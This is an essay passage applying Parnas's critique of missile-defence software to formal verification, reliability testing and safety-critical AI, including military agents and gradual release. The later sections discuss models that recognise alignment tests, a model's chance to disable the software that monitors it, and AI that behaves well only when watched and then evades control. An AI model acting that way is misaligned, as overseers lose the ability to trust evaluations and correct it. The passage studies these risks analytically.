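Machine checking has largely answered Parnas's worry about long proofs that nobody reads. A computer program checks every step, and that program can be small enough for people to inspect closely. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and nobody has to read them all to trust the result. But people still have to check that the computer proved the statement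 they meant. Fermat's theorem fits in a sentence, whereas for a missile defence they would have to check the whole specification, which Parnas expected to be enormous.

#### Concurrency and damage

Neither seL4 nor the 2026 project resolves his objection about concurrency. If two processors each carry out 20 steps, those steps can happen in about 138 billion different orders, and an error may appear in only a few of them. Klein and colleagues avoided most of this problem by verifying seL4 only for a single processor, and left multiprocessors to future work. The 2026 proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time. Parnas mentioned techniques for harder cases, so this is a limit of these two projects and may not last.

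Both projects also assume working hardware. *seL4* assumes that the processor behaves correctly. *What the Proofs Assume* still accepts that there could be faults in cache handling, handwritten low-level code and the code that starts the machine, although seL4's users no longer have to trust the compiler. Engineers could instead try to prove that a battle group keeps working after losing any two of its seven computers. But the enemy might destroy three, so dealing with damage depends partly on specifying the right number.

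### A correct proof of the wrong specification

Later work has done least to answer the objection about the missing specification. Suppose intelligence analysts report that Soviet decoys are light balloons, which cool quickly in the Earth's shadow, while heavy warheads hold their heat. The programmers write this specification: if an object's surface cools by more than 5 degrees in a minute, output "decoy"; otherwise, output "warhead". Their program subtracts the temperature at the end of the minute from the temperature at the start and checks whether the difference is more than 5.

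The proof has two cases. If the temperatures differ by more than 5, the program outputs "decoy", and if they differ by 5 or less, it outputs "warhead". Both outputs match the specification. The two cases cover every possible pair of temperatures, and a computer can check the proof in an instant.

Now the enemy hides each warhead inside a balloon. The balloon's skin cools by 8 degrees, from 20 to 12, so the program classifies it as a decoy and the defence does not fire. The proof is still correct because the program meets its specification, but the specification was wrong about decoys.

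The programmers might try a better specification, such as "never call a warhead a decoy". A program could satisfy this by calling everything a warhead, and the defence would waste its shots on decoy balloons. So they would also have to limit false alarms. To prove that a program meets both requirements, they would have to assume how the sensor readings depend on what is inside each object, which would be another guess about the enemy.

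Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what the user expects. seL4's developers likewise warn that proofs establish exactly what people have stated, which may not be what they meant. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that somebody has verified a system, because verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions.

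Proof can improve a specification, though. In the first stage of the seL4 work, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one, and about half of these changes related to design errors. Attempting a proof makes people notice forgotten cases and conflicting requirements. An AI system could also suggest tricks an enemy might try, including the balloon. Both would improve the defence, but the temperature rule is consistent, so an attempt to prove it would not expose the mistake, and nobody could know that a list of enemy tricks was complete.

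Some software has a specification that people can trust. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression library, conforms to the published standard RFC 1950. That standard defines the format, so a program that follows it is correct by definition. The designers of a missile defence cannot decide how Soviet decoys will behave, so their software could meet its specification and still fail.

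### The 20-year forecast

Parnas ended his essay on software engineering by saying that he could not build the system and did not expect the next 20 years of research to change that. Nobody had built Reagan's shield by 2005, when the forecast ended, but this is weak evidence because nobody had given a team the job and unlimited resources either. Progress in mathematical proof is better evidence that Parnas judged the pace of research well. CompCert, a verified C compiler, dates from 2005, and the seL4 team needed until 2009 to verify a few thousand lines of C under favourable assumptions.

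Parnas overstated his case in the essay on verification, where he found it "inconceivable" that anyone could convincingly prove even a small portion of the SDI software correct. A missile defence would need operating-system kernels and data-compression programs, and people can now prove such software correct against specifications they have good reason to accept.

More than 40 years after Parnas's forecast, a team building the missile-defence software could have AI write most of the code and prove that large parts of it would not crash. But these tools would not let the team test the software under realistic nuclear-war conditions, or give the team any experience of fighting such a war.

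## How the argument bears on safety-critical AI

People have applied Parnas's 1985 essays mainly to later missile defences. The connection to AI comes mostly from Parnas's own later work and from writers who make similar arguments. In both fields, a team needs good reasons to trust a system before the first use that matters.

### Later missile defences

Around 2002 the United States was planning a much smaller defence than Reagan's, against a handful of missiles from a hostile state or a few that Russia or China might fire by accident. Bowyer asked whether Parnas's argument still applied. He quoted a count showing that the country had attempted 20 intercepts in 15 years and succeeded in six. Nobody had seriously tried to hit a target that manoeuvred or hid among decoys.

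Bowyer found a better example in a dispute over software made by the contractor TRW. A whistle-blower, Nira Schwartz, alleged that the company had overstated how well its programs could distinguish warheads from decoys. A review team called the programs well designed, provided that the Pentagon's information about the enemy's warheads and decoys was correct. Parnas had argued that nobody could be sure of that information. A smaller attack puts less load on the computers, but programmers still don't know what the decoys will look like.

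Kanakia's *Who Speaks for Science?* reports a talk by Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of computing and missile defence. Slayton discussed Parnas's resignation and agreed that nobody can test a missile defence adequately. As an example of what can go wrong in untested conditions, she cited the Patriot system, whose software errors caused two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. But Patriot batteries fight small engagements, and engineers can correct the software between them, although people may die before the errors are fixed, whereas a defence against a large nuclear attack might be used only once.

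The current American programme is Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in 2025. In Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?*, an expert named Wright criticises the Pentagon for gutting the office that would have overseen its tests and for exempting it from the usual "fly before you buy" rules. Aerospace America's *The R&D Decisions That Will Shape the Success of Golden Dome* reports that the Pentagon's testing office has repeatedly pointed to limits on its ability to test complex networked defences as a whole. These complaints resemble Parnas's argument but do not apply it. More oversight and better test ranges would largely address them, whereas Parnas thought that the decisive test was impossible. The programme may also run out of money before these problems are resolved. In August 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, warned that there would be no Golden Dome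 unless Congress prioritised its funding (Defense One's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

### What Parnas wrote about AI

Early writing on quality assurance for AI software quoted Parnas's complaint that rules taken from human experts are inconsistent. Parnas returned to the subject in 2017 with *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in the Communications of the ACM. The column does not cite the 1985 essays, but it repeats their attack on rules of thumb and extends it to machine learning, which "may fail in unusual situations". Parnas argued that people can use rules of thumb safely because most people will refuse to follow a rule when it suggests something stupid, while a computer will follow it anyway. He accepted such rules where any of several answers would do, or where they only speed up a search. For example, a navigation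 program may guess which roads to try first, as long as it then makes sure that no other route is shorter.

Two of Parnas's stories involve opponents. In about 1964 a graduate student, Robert Dupchak, built a box that played penny matching, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The box consistently beat Parnas and his fellow students by storing their moves and playing as if the patterns would repeat. Anyone who knew how it worked could beat it. Parnas later examined a doctoral thesis on a program that answered questions about drawings. The program had seemed to work in its author's demonstration, but Parnas repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that it "was not designed for antagonistic users".

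Parts of the column have aged badly. Parnas thought that conventional programs were generally more efficient than neural networks, and he saw no reason to think brain-like designs were a practical way to solve problems. Neural networks now do many things that nobody knows how to program conventionally. He also wrote that "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works", which is too strong. In 1985 he thought that people always came to trust software through a record of successful use, which they can keep without understanding how the software works. But they still need reason to think that future use will resemble past use.

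In his 2018 talk *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas advised designers to use physics and mathematics to guarantee correctness, and to use collected data only to improve performance. This would allow machine learning in a critical system, as long as nobody's safety depends on what the system has learned.

### What failure-free testing can show

Parnas accepted that some safety-critical software could be trusted. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) examines how to test such software. A related paper, *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* by Parnas, Asmis and Madey, describes an approach that they believed "allows the use of software in many safety-critical applications". Reactor software is easier to write than SDI's would have been, because engineers know a great deal about how a reactor behaves and face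 no enemy trying to deceive them. Bowyer compared six kinds of system, including nuclear plants and fighter jets, against a list of six difficulties, and only SDI had them all.

The approach combined precise documents, inspection and testing. In a lecture, *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* (Parnas, 2005), Parnas reported that inspectors found 218 discrepancies in one nuclear plant's software after six years of careful testing. Only one more error was found in the next 15 years of use and change. Inspectors can find such errors when they have a document stating what each part of a program must do. A neural network's developers have no such document for its millions or billions of weights, so they must rely much more on tests.

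Parnas also showed how much evidence a run of successful tests provides. Suppose a program has a probability *p* of failing on each use, independently of other uses. The chance that it passes *N* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A program that fails on average once in 1,000 uses will pass 500 tests in a row about 61 percent of the time, and 1,000 tests about 37 percent of the time. So even 1,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

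To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse at 95 percent confidence, testers need to run enough tests that a program with that failure rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Solving 0.999ᴺ = 0.05 gives *N* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, which rounds up to 2,995 tests. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the failure rate. If programmers correct a failure found in testing, they have changed the program, and testers must start the count again. The same applies when a developer retrains a model.

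Testing on this scale is feasible for some systems. The software that shuts down one nuclear reactor had to handle 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed to show with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Stricter targets soon become impractical to test. One safety-critical processor for urban trains had a limit of one failure in a trillion hours, and a single processor would have to run without a failure for about 340 million years to show that it met this limit.

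Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that governments have not done this for AI and that AI companies are setting their own, lower standards instead. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. They want military AI to meet established safety standards, and they reject average human performance as a substitute because AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. Their argument is another parallel to Parnas's. Unpredictable failures also make testing harder, because testers cannot tell where to concentrate their tests.

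#### Whether the tests resemble actual use

The formula assumes that test cases come from the same mix of situations that the program will meet in service. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) argues that statistical claims about software often rest on unjustified assumptions. The formula's assumption about test cases is often false for a trained model. Testing a self-driving car on 3,000 trips in dry weather, for example, gives little evidence of how it will handle snow.

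Rare errors are much more dangerous when an adversary can exploit them. Suppose that an air-defence battery's network misclassifies one in every million images of aircraft. A test on 3,000 random images would almost certainly reveal no errors. But an enemy who discovers what the misclassified images have in common might be able to paint every aircraft to match, and the network would then fail nearly every time. A player who knew about Dupchak's box could exploit it in the same way.

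Parnas described a further difficulty in his 2005 lecture, that of testing systems with memory. For a program that responds to events as they happen, a test is a whole sequence of inputs, and some errors appear only after the program has run for a long time. He recommended periodically clearing most of the memory so that testers would know when one test had ended and another could begin.

Many AI agents plan, use software tools and keep notes between sessions, and this memory is part of what makes them useful. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found that agents weaken the assumptions behind those practices. An agent with memory may not be the same system that testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has deliberately changed it. If it does 3,000 tasks in one continuous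 session, the testers may have run one long test instead of 3,000 short ones. Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot support broad claims about how these systems will behave in the field, but they think better methods could support narrower claims, such as that an agent will stay within a defined mission or that other software will block certain actions.

#### Models that suspect a test

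Tests can also differ from actual use because a model recognises them as tests. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to break the rules. A model may write in its reasoning that it could be in such an evaluation.

A remark of this kind does not show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test, or that it would misbehave in use. It might suspect a test just as often with real users, or it might act the same way whether or not it suspects one. But testers need evidence that one of these is true. Suppose they run 3,000 cases and see no misbehaviour, but the model writes that it suspects a test in 96 percent of them. If only the other 120 cases are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, testers can rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 40 or worse, rather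 than 1 in 1,000. Even those 120 are doubtful, since a model may suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning.

Missile-defence software would have responded the same way to a drill and a real attack if both had supplied the same data, but nobody knew what data a real attack would produce. AI testers often have records of real use and can make their tests more convincing by building them from those records. This will not help much with situations that have never happened, such as a model's first real chance to disable the software that monitors it.

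### Guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want to replace this kind of sampling with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

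For example, a neural network might choose the dose in an insulin pump. The specification requires that the patient's blood sugar never fall below 4 units. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers it by at most 2. A small conventional program reads the current level, multiplies the proposed dose by 2, and blocks any dose that could take the level below 4. At a reading of 10, it allows at most 3 units of insulin, because 10 − (2 × 3) = 4. The proof covers every dose the network could propose, so nobody has to understand the network. Parnas recommended this division of labour in 2018, with mathematics providing the safety and learned behaviour improving the results.

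But suppose the patient has been exercising, and each unit of insulin now lowers the level by 3. A dose of 3 takes it from 10 to 1, which could kill. The proof is valid, but it relied on a wrong world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued more generally that proofs about symbols are not guarantees about the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model well enough.

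Dickson's objection is similar to Parnas's point about SDI's specification, but it is stronger for some uses than for others. Doctors can measure how exercise affects thousands of patients and correct the pump's world model, because patients' bodies do not change in order to defeat it. An enemy, however, changes its decoys to defeat a missile defence. The specification also becomes harder to write as the system's job broadens. "Keep blood sugar above 4" is easy to state and check, whereas nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that would cover everything a general-purpose assistant might be asked to do. So guarantees look most promising for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, and much less so for AI that has to deal with people who adapt to it.

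### Releasing AI gradually

Parnas's argument does not apply to most AI systems, because they do not have to work the first time. A developer can offer a new model to a few users, watch what happens, and correct or withdraw it, a trial that SDI could not have had. Parnas noted in 2005 that "Some companies use customers to get more tests". If a program fails once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 customers who each use it 30 times have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one failure. The developer also sees real requests and no longer has to guess what actual use looks like.

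This is a good answer for a translation service, or for a program that suggests code for someone to check, but it requires people to notice the failures. In the 2017 column, Parnas warned that programs that almost always work can be dangerous because people learn to depend on them. Users may overlook a failure or find that they can no longer manage without the program. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) similarly ties trust in AI to how well people can audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

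Fixing software after release also requires everyone to survive the first serious failure. If an AI system for nuclear warning mistook a satellite launch for an attack, and its country fired missiles in response, a software update could not undo the damage. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies if the model later turns out to help people make biological weapons. Developers might also be unable to correct an AI system that evaded their control. If it had behaved well whenever it judged that people were watching, a gradual release would have given the developers false confidence.

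Military command systems fall in between. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues recommend introducing such systems in stages, monitoring them, and setting conditions under which old test results expire. This approach adapts gradual release for the armed forces and should reveal many ordinary errors.

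However, exercises and small operations would provide much less evidence about a major war, in which a capable enemy could use secret deceptions against every copy of the system at once. If commanders have hours to compare an agent's advice with other information, they may catch a mistake and correct the system afterwards. But when they have ten minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles, even one serious mistake could cause a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct the system.
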